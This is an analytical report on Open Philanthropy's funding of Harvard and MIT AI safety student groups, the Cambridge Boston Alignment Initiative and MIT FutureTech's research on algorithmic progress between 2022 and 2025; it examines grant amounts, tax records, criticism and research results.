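# Open Philanthropy's funding of AI safety groups and AI research in Boston, 2022–2025

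## How the Harvard and MIT student groups began and what the first grants bought, 2022 to February 2023

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organisation that funds work on global health, farm animal welfare, science and, since 2015, the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and reports giving more than $4 billion since its founding (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Between 2022 and 2025, it gave a small part of that money to recipients in the Boston area: student groups at Harvard and MIT concerned with AI safety (the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm), a nonprofit that supports those groups, and researchers at MIT, Harvard and Northeastern.

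Open Philanthropy usually pays its grants through an outside body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Open Philanthropy's staff look into an applicant, approve the grant conditionally and recommend it to the outside body, which does the legal checks, makes the formal decision and sends the money. Nearly all recommended grants are paid. Of roughly 200 grants that Open Philanthropy conditionally approved in 2016, over 98% went through, and in the few exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone.

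Open Philanthropy has two relevant programmes. The first, described in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, funds technical research that could make accidents less likely, and work on strategy and policy. The second, capacity building, funds people. *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* says it aims to "increase the number of people who aim to prevent catastrophic events" and to help them. Its team was formerly called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", after the movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good. The programme has made more than 1,080 grants totalling over $350 million. They average about $320,000 each, compared with about $1.5 million in the AI risk programme. The case for funding people is that the field has too few of them. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen's later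 account of the foundation's strategy, describes a "severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck" and contrasts AI safety with climate science, which has tens of thousands of researchers.

### A reading group at Harvard

Alexander "Xander" Davies, a Harvard undergraduate, founded the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) in the spring of 2022. Davies told The Harvard Crimson a year later that the idea came after starting machine learning research and encountering arguments that increasingly powerful AI systems might endanger humanity. About 15 students from Harvard and MIT met weekly over dinner to read papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. They spent about half of each two-hour meeting reading in silence and the rest discussing the papers.

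Davies recruited by writing individually to people already known to be interested, and nearly all of them joined. Students generally had to be considering a career in alignment to be admitted. Recruitment benefited a good deal from the full semester organisers had just spent on outreach about existential risk at Harvard, with reading groups, weekly dinners and free copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. The first 15 members are therefore weak evidence of whether a new group could find such people without earlier outreach.

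The founders pitched alignment differently, presenting it as an interesting technical problem that also matters enormously and putting the moral case second. They reasoned that this would appeal to students who enjoy hard problems but don't care about effective altruism. Reading and doing research would also build the skills and credibility needed for a job in the field, and working on problems together would be more cheerful than discussing catastrophe. In *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, a long review of the autumn published in December 2022, the organisers credited this framing with much of their success in recruiting and advised other universities to copy it.

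The separation from effective altruism was one of emphasis, though. In September 2022 HAIST joined two other student groups in hosting Harvard EA's *Intro to EA + Open House*, which introduced the movement and then held an open house for all their programmes. A technical pitch also has a drawback, which one of the organisers pointed out in reply to a student group at the University of Southern California. It draws people who are excited about AI but do not much care about safety. Teaching machine learning to students who then make AI more capable would be a poor use of money by the group's own standards.

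### The first office

For the first grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports effective altruism groups and events, "to rent and refurbish a temporary office space for one year" for HAIST. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard AI Safety Office* dates the award to August 2022. Open Philanthropy's public note on the grant is two sentences long and gives no reasoning. The money probably went to the Centre because a legal entity had to receive it and HAIST did not yet have its own nonprofit.

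In the same month, the Centre for Effective Altruism received $8,875,000 over five years to lease and refurbish a nearby office for around 50 people at organisations connected with effective altruism (Good Ventures, *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard Square Coworking Space*). That is about $1.8 million a year, seven times what HAIST's office cost. In May, Ahmid and Michel (2022) had set out the plan in *Do you want to work in the new Boston EA office*, which described a professional coworking space with a section for student outreach, due to open in the first half of 2023. Kaleem Ahmid, the project manager, also helped to open the HAIST office. HAIST's one-year "temporary" lease, starting in late 2022, may have been a stopgap until the larger office was ready, but this is an inference from the dates and the people involved.

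By March 2023, the group had 35 members and roughly 50 other students in its fellowship, according to The Harvard Crimson. The $250,000 for the office, including refurbishment, works out to about $2,900 per person for the year across those 85 people. Members also used the office for daily work and socials, so more people than that passed through.

### Autumn 2022

Over the next three months the single reading group became two organisations, HAIST and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). Their main activity was an introductory fellowship, an unpaid reading group for newcomers that ran for about ten weeks. Sam Marks, who later worked on interpretability, organised the fellowship. More than 230 people applied, about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly groups, and about 60 were still attending when the organisers' *Update* appeared. Participants included undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs in mathematics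 and computer science.

The fellowship retained 60 of the 130 people who enrolled, or 46%, and about a quarter of everyone who applied. Both figures are approximate because the organisers rounded the counts, and some of the 60 may have left later, since the fellowship was still running. The organisers describe attrition at MIT as "significantly higher" but published no separate figures, so it is only clear that Harvard retained more than 46% and MIT less. The gap could be large. If each campus had enrolled 65 people and MIT had kept 20 of them, Harvard would have kept 40, or 62%.

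The fellowship took its syllabus from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course designed by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. The original course ran for seven weeks, with 90-minute meetings and reading to do at home. Marks and the other organisers extended it to ten weeks of two-hour meetings and had participants do all the reading during the meetings, where they provided food and printed copies. They found that people understood more and argued better when they had just read the text, and that alternating between reading and discussion kept long meetings from dragging. Reading during meetings also prevents the most common reading group failure, where half the participants have not done the reading.

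The organisers chose the discussion leaders with equal care. All but one of these facilitators had done research on their group's topic. Most were doctoral students, and some worked full time as researchers. If a reading went badly in Monday's groups, the organisers tried to replace it before the later groups met. They sometimes gave different groups different readings to see which worked better. More than a dozen organisers each put in over ten hours a week, and several worked more or less full time.

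Even so, over half of those enrolled dropped out before the end. One commenter, planning something similar at Stanford, asked whether ten people to a group was too many. The organisers thought the problem was the order of the material. Many participants' favourite part was recent work on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but it came only in weeks seven and eight, "after many participants had already dropped out". The organisers planned to move the technical material forward. Their explanation is reasonable, but the praise came only from people who had stayed until week seven, so it doesn't show whether those who left earlier would have liked the material too. The organiser who worried about attracting students with no interest in safety also saw the opening weeks on safety as a useful filter, since people who find them dull can leave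 before the technical part begins. Moving interpretability to the front would probably raise retention but weaken that filter.

Two reading groups on AI governance (the policies and institutions that steer how AI develops) were smaller but had far better retention, keeping 14 of their 15 participants. The same Stanford commenter suspected that these participants were already committed to the subject, and with numbers this small, that is probably the best explanation.

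The research programme matched 20 undergraduate and graduate students with mentors in AI safety and governance. It suffered from being planned late and not launching until late October, and most of the students did little research that term. One organiser estimated that there were six to ten projects, each with one to three students, and that hardly any of the students had done research before. This organiser saw the programme mostly as training and told students outright that some of the projects were unlikely to be useful for alignment.

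The groups also held two retreats, and 85 people attended at least one. Besides students and mentors, there were guests from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, from safety organisations such as Redwood Research, and from Open Philanthropy itself, so the funder saw some of what it was paying for. The organisers called the retreats "unusually impactful" because several participants at each said they had become significantly more likely to go into alignment or a related field. They did not report how many participants said this or how many responses they had in total. People often feel this way just after a good retreat, so what they were doing a year or two later would be better evidence of its effect.

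The organisers had meant to spend the autumn on machine learning training and research for students who were already engaged. But the fellowship attracted so many good applicants that they turned to introductory teaching instead. This left experienced members, especially at MIT, with little to do until late in the term, and the organisers listed it among their mistakes. They also did not always know who was doing what, and some duplicated each other's work.

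### A nonprofit beside the groups

Kuhan Jeyapragasan and Trevor Levin, who had organised the retreats, formed the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) in late 2022, partly to address these problems. Their co-founders were Davies and Alexandra. CBAI's announcement in December listed what the area lacked, including office space, advanced programmes, research, internships and jobs. It was hiring for full-time posts from the start, including a co-director and an operations director.

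A student group has trouble signing a lease or employing staff, and its leaders graduate. Davies and the deputy director, Max Nadeau, were both due to leave Harvard in 2023. CBAI's profile on the funding platform Manifund, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, describes it as the student teams' fiscal sponsor, meaning it receives and administers money for groups that lack the legal standing to do so. Grants could now go to a body in Cambridge whose purpose was to support these two groups, whereas the first had gone through a large organisation with many other concerns.

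CBAI's first money from Open Philanthropy came almost at once, in two grants totalling $284,629. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Machine Learning Bootcamps* dates the award to January 2023. The grants paid for a student research programme at Harvard and MIT, and for bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge that taught machine learning to people who wanted to work on alignment. The Cambridge bootcamp followed a Redwood Research curriculum and took students who were interested in safety but had little experience of machine learning. The fellowship had crowded out this kind of training in the autumn. Open Philanthropy gave no breakdown between the two cities, so the share that went to Berkeley is unknown.

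Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, a summary of American nonprofit tax returns, lists two amounts that the Open Philanthropy Action Fund paid CBAI in 2023: $173,400 for bootcamps and $146,200 for a research programme. Together they are about $35,000 more than the announced figure. The returns may divide the money differently or include another grant. Open Philanthropy's announcements are a good guide to what a grant was for, but they give only a rough idea of how much CBAI received.

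In February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended the third award, $143,751 to CBAI to rent office space for MAIA. It filed this grant under capacity building, but had filed the one for the Harvard office under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Both grants paid for offices for sister organisations, so the label on a small grant like these is weak evidence of what the foundation hoped to get from it. The three awards total $678,380, of which 58% went on offices.

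### Did the office make the difference?

The organisers' case for offices rests on the contrast between the two campuses. HAIST held almost all its meetings in its office, where rooms were always available, food was easy to arrange and newcomers ran into experienced members between sessions. MAIA met in classrooms scattered around MIT and, in the organisers' view, "suffered substantially" for it. The people who dropped out were also at MIT.

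But the campuses differed in other ways, as the organisers' *Update* acknowledges. MIT's programme started later in the term, and fewer groups of friends took part together, so fewer students had friends there as a reason to keep attending. The organisers also wondered whether MIT students simply dislike reading groups. In addition, HAIST had existed since the spring and had a core of members who knew each other, while MAIA was new. Any of these differences could have raised dropout at MIT even if the office had no effect, and a comparison of only two campuses can't separate them.

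HAIST's own history is slight evidence against the claim. In its first term it had no office, only a good room and dinner once a week, and its meetings were well attended. However, that was a group of 15 committed people, and the logistics are different for a dozen groups that include newcomers. It is easy to believe the more modest claim that an office saves organisers a lot of trouble and gives members somewhere to work together, but a funder can't work out from that how many of the 130 would have left anyway.

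MAIA's new office might have offered a cleaner test of whether an office improves retention, since the same group would have gone from having no office to having one. But the organisers also planned to address the late start, the missing friend groups and the format in the same semester, so the office would have been one of four possible reasons for any improvement in retention at MIT.

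## From office rent to yearly budgets: the student groups, March 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, a month after paying for MAIA's office, Open Philanthropy recommended $387,741 to CBAI for outreach and educational programmes, including support for the Harvard and MIT groups. The earlier grants had each bought something specific, such as an office or a bootcamp. This one paid for the groups' work more generally, and by the end of the year each group had a grant of its own worth over half a million dollars. Open Philanthropy announced these ten grants to CBAI between March 2023 and May 2025:

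| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | $387,741 | Outreach and education, including both student groups |
| August 2023 | $38,220 | Workshop for organisers of university AI groups |
| September 2023 | $151,678 | Office lease for HAIST |
| November 2023 | $550,000 | Education and outreach by HAIST |
| December 2023 | $612,470 | Operating costs and office space for MAIA |
| December 2023 | $66,950 | Workshop for organisers |
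| July 2024 | $78,000 | Workshop for organisers |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs for both groups |
| May 2025 | $350,000 | Summer research fellowship |
| May 2025 | $140,000 | Conference with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center |

These come to $3,545,059, and the earlier money for bootcamps and MAIA's first office brings CBAI's total to $3,973,439. That figure omits at least one grant. Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, which summarizes the tax returns of a sister body that pays some of the foundation's grants, lists $180,000 to CBAI in 2024 for a cybersecurity bootcamp. CBAI's reported revenue suggests that it did not receive all of it that year, so the true total is probably between $3.97 million and $4.15 million.

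The announcements give no end dates, but the amounts look like yearly budgets. HAIST's grant of November 2023 and MAIA's of December 2023 add up to $1,162,470. Less than a year later, Good Ventures recorded almost the same amount, $1,170,000, for the two groups together. By then HAIST had become the AI Safety Student Team (AISST).

Open Philanthropy's later grant for HAIST's office came 13 months after the first, which had covered a "temporary" space for a year. It was about $98,000 smaller, perhaps because the rooms no longer needed refurbishing. The later grant is some evidence that the first lease wasn't a stopgap, since the larger effective altruism office nearby should have been open by then. However, that office may have been delayed.

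The three workshops each lasted several days and were for people who run university AI groups, so CBAI was probably training organisers from well beyond Boston. The grant for a workshop doubled in under a year, from $38,220 to $78,000. Open Philanthropy did not publish attendance, so the increase could reflect higher attendance or a more expensive event.

### Who else paid for CBAI?

Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CBAI's funding, at least in 2023 and 2024. According to Grantable, CBAI reported revenue of $1,497,763 in 2023 and $1,968,408 in 2024, a total of $3,466,171. The Open Philanthropy grants announced for those years come to $3,483,439, slightly more than that. Announced grants can exceed revenue because a grant awarded in one year may arrive in the next, and the amount paid sometimes differs from the amount announced.

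The payers' tax returns are a better check. Grantable lists three payers: the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($2,399,420), the Open Philanthropy Action Fund ($975,986) and the Good Ventures Foundation ($151,678). The Action Fund is plainly Open Philanthropy under another name. ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists Cari Tuna as the fund's president, and Dustin Moskovitz, Alexander Berger (Open Philanthropy's chief executive) and Holden Karnofsky (its former co-chief executive) among the directors.

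The Silicon Valley Community Foundation pays out money for many donors, so its name alone doesn't show the source of the money, but its payments to CBAI match Open Philanthropy's grants to the dollar. It paid CBAI $550,000 in 2023, the amount of HAIST's November grant. In 2024 it paid $1,849,420, the sum of MAIA's December 2023 grant, the workshop grant of the same month and the October 2024 grant for both groups. The December 2023 awards therefore counted towards 2024.

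The Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* shows that its tax year runs from July to June, which is probably why Grantable lists HAIST's September 2023 lease under 2024. If the lease payment belongs in 2023, the three payers gave CBAI $1,497,664 that year, $99 less than CBAI's total revenue.

For 2024 the same calculation gives $2,029,420, about $61,000 more than CBAI reported. The cybersecurity bootcamp most likely explains the difference, since all the other money listed for that year matches announced grants. CBAI may have received only part of the $180,000, or returned some of it. Either way, CBAI is unlikely to have had another large donor that year.

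CBAI spent about $1.1 million in each of the two years and ended 2024 with $1.36 million in assets, enough for about 15 months at that rate. Much of this was presumably the October 2024 grant, which had arrived at most three months earlier, so it was closer to the next year's budget than to a reserve. If Open Philanthropy had declined to renew, both groups would have had about a year to find another funder for their offices and staff. CBAI's reliance on one funder also means that no other donor had independently judged its work worth funding.

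### The Washington Post's criticism

In July 2023, Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post wrote a critical article about the movement to recruit students into AI safety and its donors. The article, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), centres on Stanford, where Open Philanthropy had given more than $1.5 million to two professors, Steve Luby and Paul Edwards, to start an initiative on existential risk. Harvard and MIT appear only in a list of about 20 campuses with new AI safety groups.

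Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's work on ethical AI, said that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other critics argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending and models trained on artists' work without payment. Edwards, though a recipient of the money, worried that students were getting their ideas from online forums where users review each other's posts without academic experts. The founder of Stanford's group had written that it would avoid approaching AI professors who did not share its outlook.

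Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that present harms deserve a robust response, but that they and the catastrophic risks both stem from AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. That may well describe a lending algorithm that turns out to be racist, since its developers probably didn't want that. But companies that train models on artists' work do so deliberately, and better control over the models would not help the artists. Levine also argued that the foundation had chosen the catastrophic risks partly because others neglected them as speculative, much as people had neglected pandemics before the coronavirus. That is a reason for one foundation to specialise, but it does not address the complaint about public attention, which a well-funded movement can shift whatever its reasons.

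Edwards's worry about academia fits Boston less well than Stanford. Doctoral students led most of the reading groups at Harvard and MIT in 2022. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 2023 that HAIST's projects included new methods for detecting anomalous behaviour by AI and for finding which components of a system produce a particular behaviour, both of which are recognisable machine learning research. Stephen Casper, an MIT graduate student and member of HAIST, also warned in the newspaper that advances in technology can concentrate power in a few hands, a concern that many of the movement's critics share.

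Tiku also described the foundation's strategy as building a pipeline of young people who would join leading AI companies and press for change from inside. Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law had co-founded one of those companies, Anthropic. This part of the criticism does apply to Boston, where staff from Anthropic and OpenAI had been guests at the students' retreats. Someone who thinks these companies are making the world more dangerous could reasonably object to the retreats as a way of recruiting for them.

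There was also a dispute over money. According to the Anchorage Daily News, Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a "pipeline of talent". Its new university organiser fellowship, which funded students to run groups, paid undergraduates up to $80,000 a year. Health insurance could add $14,500, and groups could get another $100,000 a year for expenses.

An Open Philanthropy employee replied publicly that the half billion was roughly the foundation's total spending on AI over eight years, and that under 5% of it had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. That puts student spending below about $25 million. CBAI's grants and HAIST's first office came to $1.07 million by July 2023. If the foundation counted all of that money as student spending, these two campuses had received at least 4% of its student spending.

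The employee also explained that the $80,000 was for a student who takes a year off to organise full time in an expensive city. Most organisers received much less, and nearly all groups had budgets well under $100,000. The employee gave one American group's $7,500 budget as a typical example: about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books and other reading, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat.

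This is a good reply about the typical group, but Harvard and MIT were far from typical. If they split the October 2024 grant evenly, each got $585,000, which is 78 times the example budget and three times the combined maximum for an organiser and a group in the Post's article.

Offices explain part of the difference, since the example budget includes no rent. The grants for MAIA's first office and HAIST's second one total $295,429, as much as the entire budgets of 39 typical groups. If rents stayed near that level, they took up about a quarter of CBAI's spending in 2024 and left roughly $810,000 for staff, food, retreats, workshops and courses.

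Staff pay probably accounts for most of the rest, though CBAI's published figures cover only officers' pay. In 2024 Annie Barnett, treasurer until June, worked full time and received $38,440. Carson Ezell, who succeeded her, worked about five hours a week and received $8,143. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin and Sam Marks served on the board without pay for about an hour a week each. These hours are too few to run an organisation that spends $1.1 million a year, so other employees must have done most of the work.

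The comparison is somewhat unfair to Boston, because a typical group's budget leaves out some of its labour. Volunteers do much of this work, and the foundation paid some organisers through separate stipends. Including a part-time organiser's pay would bring a typical group's cost to perhaps tens of thousands of dollars.

Even so, the money per student in Boston was high. HAIST received $701,678 for its office and activities in autumn 2023. If it still had the 85 members and fellowship participants it had that spring, and the money lasted a year, that would be about $8,300 per person, more than the typical group's budget. The foundation may have believed that Harvard and MIT students are much more likely than others to do important research, and that an office and full-time staff help them do it. It did not publish a comparison with what the same $1.17 million could have done if split among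 156 groups at $7,500 each.

### The handover to Kairos

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy stopped running its university group funding programme. It announced that it was "handing over the funding for most university AI safety groups to Kairos", a nonprofit that trains people for the field. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025), Kairos's own announcement, is dated 22 July. Open Philanthropy said its view of the groups' value had not changed. It wanted to move small grants elsewhere where it could, and thought Kairos could support organisers more actively than Open Philanthropy had.

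The announcement did not say which groups "most" excluded, but Harvard's and MIT's were probably among them. The new scheme replaced the university organiser fellowship, whereas the Boston groups had received their money through named grants to CBAI. The amounts were also very different. A million-dollar grant for two groups would be hard for a new programme to take over, and Covarrubias and Topaz offered each group only $500 to start, followed by money for meals, room bookings and similar expenses under a budget drawn up with a mentor. They promised funding at about the same level as before, with stipends only for some graduate organisers.

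Experienced organisers who didn't need a mentor could still apply to Kairos for support grants all year round, including extra money for particular events. AISST or MAIA could have used these for a hackathon, for example, without giving up CBAI's support. Kairos also planned to give groups with no legal entity a spending card through BERI, a nonprofit that would act as their fiscal sponsor, but the Boston groups already had CBAI for that.

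### From student groups to research fellowships

The two grants of May 2025 were for new kinds of activity. Longterm Wiki records $140,000 for a three-day conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Members of AISST, which had begun with 15 students reading over dinner, ran it with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, an established centre that studies the internet and society. The conference was meant to bring together researchers, public intellectuals and policymakers. The Stanford group, by contrast, had a policy of keeping away from unsympathetic professors.

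The larger grant, $350,000, went to the first summer research fellowship run by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). The fellowship was paid and full-time, unlike the students' introductory fellowship. CBAI offered up to 15 people $8,000 each for two months, with housing or up to $2,500 a month towards it, two meals a day, computing resources and 24-hour use of an office near Harvard Square. Mentors came from universities including Harvard, MIT and Northeastern, safety organisations such as Redwood Research, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Some fellows could also work in the offices of the Berkman Klein Center or of MIT FutureTech, Neil Thompson's research group.

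If CBAI filled all 15 places and had no other money for the programme, the grant provided about $23,300 per fellow. The stipend and maximum housing payment would take $13,000 of that, leaving about $10,000 for food, computing and research managers.

CBAI has since built its programme around these fellowships. It announced a second one, for February to April 2026, with the same stipend for ten weeks and up to $10,000 in computing for each fellow. *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* offers more generous terms, with a stipend of $10,000 for nine weeks and the same computing allowance. Both undergraduates and postdocs can apply, so CBAI no longer recruits only students.

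When the founders of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) announced it in 2022, they described it as a way to support students in Boston and Cambridge who wanted careers in AI safety. In *Fellowship Operations Associate*, an advertisement for a job starting in May 2026, CBAI calls itself a research organisation that also runs fellowships. It planned to hold these in spring, summer and autumn, double the number of fellows and quadruple its staff. By June, Jobera listed seven vacancies at CBAI, including a programme lead for work on AI and biology at $110,000 to $130,000 a year.

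The student groups are now a smaller part of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's (CBAI) work. Its *Apply now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety* promised fellows shared workspace, talks and workshops with AISST and MAIA. In February 2026 CBAI was also looking for someone to work 20 to 25 hours a week on operations for the two groups and its own research programmes. CBAI's tax data stop at 2024, so they don't show who is paying for its expansion or whether it still depends as heavily on one foundation.

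### What came of it

There is little evidence on the student groups. The last membership figures are HAIST's from March 2023, before most of the money arrived. CBAI has not published comparable figures for the years of the large operating grants, or a count of how many former members went on to work in AI safety.

More information is available about the 2025 summer fellows, all of it from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's (CBAI's) own recruitment material. CBAI says that members of the first cohort joined Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Constellation, an AI safety research centre, while others started their own research group or presented reports to policymakers in Washington. In a later job advertisement, CBAI also lists Redwood Research as an employer and mentions papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and a spotlight paper at an interpretability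 workshop held alongside NeurIPS, another such conference. In the earlier notice, CBAI wrote only that fellows had been "accepted into NeurIPS", which sounds like the main conference. If both refer to the same paper, the achievement is more modest than that, because workshops usually accept papers more easily.

These are respectable results for a cohort of at most 15 within a year. But CBAI doesn't say how many fellows produced them, and two or three strong people could account for nearly all of them. About half the fellows received funding to continue for one to four months. These extensions were part of CBAI's own programme, so they show that CBAI was pleased with the fellows but are weak evidence of what anyone else thought.

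It is even harder to tell what the grants changed. CBAI selects fellows through an application, an interview with CBAI, an interview with the mentor and often a test task. Someone who passes all of these already has a good chance of publishing a paper or finding a job at Goodfire. Without CBAI, some of the fellows would probably have worked with the same mentors or joined another programme. The effect on the students is hard to judge for the same reason, since HAIST admitted people who were already considering careers in alignment, and Harvard and MIT had selected them before that.

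CBAI could learn about the fellowship's effect by tracking the applicants it nearly accepted. If most of them had jobs similar to the fellows' two years later, the fellowship probably made little difference to careers, though it might still have produced research that nobody else would have done. With 15 fellows in a cohort, CBAI would need several rounds to detect anything but a very large effect. The same comparison would be difficult for the student groups, because the founders invited likely members individually in 2022 and nearly all of them joined, leaving hardly anyone to compare them with.

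## Neil Thompson's research on computing and AI progress at MIT, 2020 to 2025

MIT FutureTech, one of the places where CBAI's summer fellows could work in 2025, had by then received far more from Open Philanthropy than CBAI had. Its director, Neil Thompson, studies how progress in computing happens and what it does to the economy. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to MIT for this research:

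| Award date | Amount | Period | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | $550,688 | Not stated | Three projects on algorithms, computing and costs |
| March 2022 | $13,277,348 | Four years | New staff and a larger lab |
| July 2023 | $2,911,324 | Four years | Research on AI and computing trends |
| January 2025 | $3,600,000 | Not stated | Research on AI and computing trends |

The last three total $19,788,672, about five times the grants announced for CBAI.

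Open Philanthropy gave the most detail about the work planned under the smallest grant. Thompson's team would study how better algorithms affect economic growth, collect data on the performance and computing needs of machine learning methods, and estimate the cost of deep learning projects. An earlier Good Ventures record lists the grant at $275,344, exactly half the later figure, so Open Philanthropy seems to have doubled it when it updated the amount in October 2021.

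The 2022 grant was 24 times larger and paid for the launch of FutureTech. Thompson would also use it to "hire new staff and expand his lab work", according to Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)*. The grant provided about $3.3 million a year, and the 2023 grant added roughly $730,000 a year. Open Philanthropy called the 2025 award a "gift". Universities usually attach fewer conditions to gifts than to research grants, so Thompson may have had more freedom in spending it.

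### Why would a funder worried about AI risk pay for this?

The foundation did not explain in its four announcements how measuring computing trends would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the 2020 grant, gave a general explanation that year in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, where he wrote that the foundation often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would be good or bad. For example, tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risks, or it might favour countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics more cooperative by raising economic growth, or it might leave too little time to work out safeguards.

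Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty." In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected benefit is 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20. A funder in this position has good reason to pay for research on how AI is likely to develop before pushing for particular policies, and Muehlhauser listed such research among the foundation's priorities.

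Muehlhauser also listed a 2020 paper by Thompson and colleagues among work that had probably improved the odds of a good outcome, though presumably "by only a very small amount". Five years later, Berger and Oehlsen put research on scaling laws and forecasts of AI timelines under "visibility", one of the three parts of the foundation's AI strategy.

MIT described the purpose differently. MIT CSAIL's *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project* presents the group as an effort to understand how computing creates economic growth. The group was inspired by Thompson's work on what happens as Moore's law, the long trend of fitting more transistors on a chip, ends. The announcement doesn't mention catastrophic risks from AI, which is consistent with Muehlhauser's approach of funding useful work whatever the grantee's motives.

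But it is also unclear whether the research does more good than harm. Thompson told CSAIL that it would help people to "target our innovation efforts", and a good account of what makes AI improve is useful to anyone who wants to improve it faster. Muehlhauser did not know whether faster progress would be good. The grants make sense if governments and safety researchers learn more from the findings than AI companies do. That is plausible because the companies have their own data, but the foundation published no argument for it.

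### Halving every eight months

The group's most relevant result for AI forecasting is an estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given quality. If methods improve quickly, AI can advance even without more chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the rate from 2012 to 2023. Three of the nine authors, including Thompson, were affiliated with FutureTech, and most of the team worked at Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

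Thompson and his coauthors collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard sets of text, two of them taken from Wikipedia. The score was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. For 231 models they also had the publication date, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the amount of training data. They kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50, because near-copies would make the estimate look more certain than it was.

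Their starting point was a known scaling law, which relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. A model's total error falls as N and D grow, but each further increase helps less.

Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, growing by a constant percentage each year. A newer model with a billion parameters might perform like an older one with two billion. They fitted the growth rates to best explain why newer models outperform older ones of the same size. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so gains in the two multiply. If better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective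 data every 12 months, effective compute would double every eight months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

They tried about 90 versions of this model and compared how well each predicted held-back results. In the preferred version in the March 2024 preprint, the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls to about an eighth in two years, so a month-long training run that once took 8,000 chips would take about 1,000.

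The uncertainty is larger than the preprint's interval suggests. In the version presented at NeurIPS later that year, Ho and colleagues put the halving time at 6.1 months with their preferred model and 7.5 months when they pooled all the models. They kept "approximately every 8 months" as the headline but widened the interval to between 2 and 22 months to include disagreement between models. Two years of progress would cut the compute needed to about 47% of the original amount at the slowest rate and to less than a four-thousandth at the fastest, though the researchers doubted the fastest rates. The paper is good evidence that methods improved quickly, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the halving time was five months or twelve.

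It also counts better training data as algorithmic progress, because the model can't separate cleaner text from better use of the same text. More compute still contributed more than better methods did, as Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the performance improvement to larger models and datasets.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. The researchers warned against taking this figure literally, because they never observed so large a gain in their data and some innovations may help only large models. They also tested versions of their statistical model in which the benefit of scale changes over time, and these fit the data almost as well as their preferred version. So the data don't show whether better methods reduce compute needs by the same fraction for all developers or by more for large ones.

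Neither version of the paper lists a funder. Collecting data on performance and compute was one of the projects promised in 2020, but Open Philanthropy also funded Epoch, and FutureTech has received money from the National Science Foundation, Microsoft and others. The paper therefore can't be credited to any of the four grants.

### Do small developers benefit as much?

FutureTech took up the question of scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025 and revised in 2026. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures for the work, and from the Sloan Foundation and Microsoft for two of the authors, but they don't say which grant paid for it.

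Thompson and his colleagues rebuilt old methods and measured the difference instead of comparing published scores. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and replaced its newer components one at a time with older ones. Most components saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicts a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, the network type commonly used before the Transformer, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold. Including other researchers' estimates for better data and other improvements brought the total to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold estimate.

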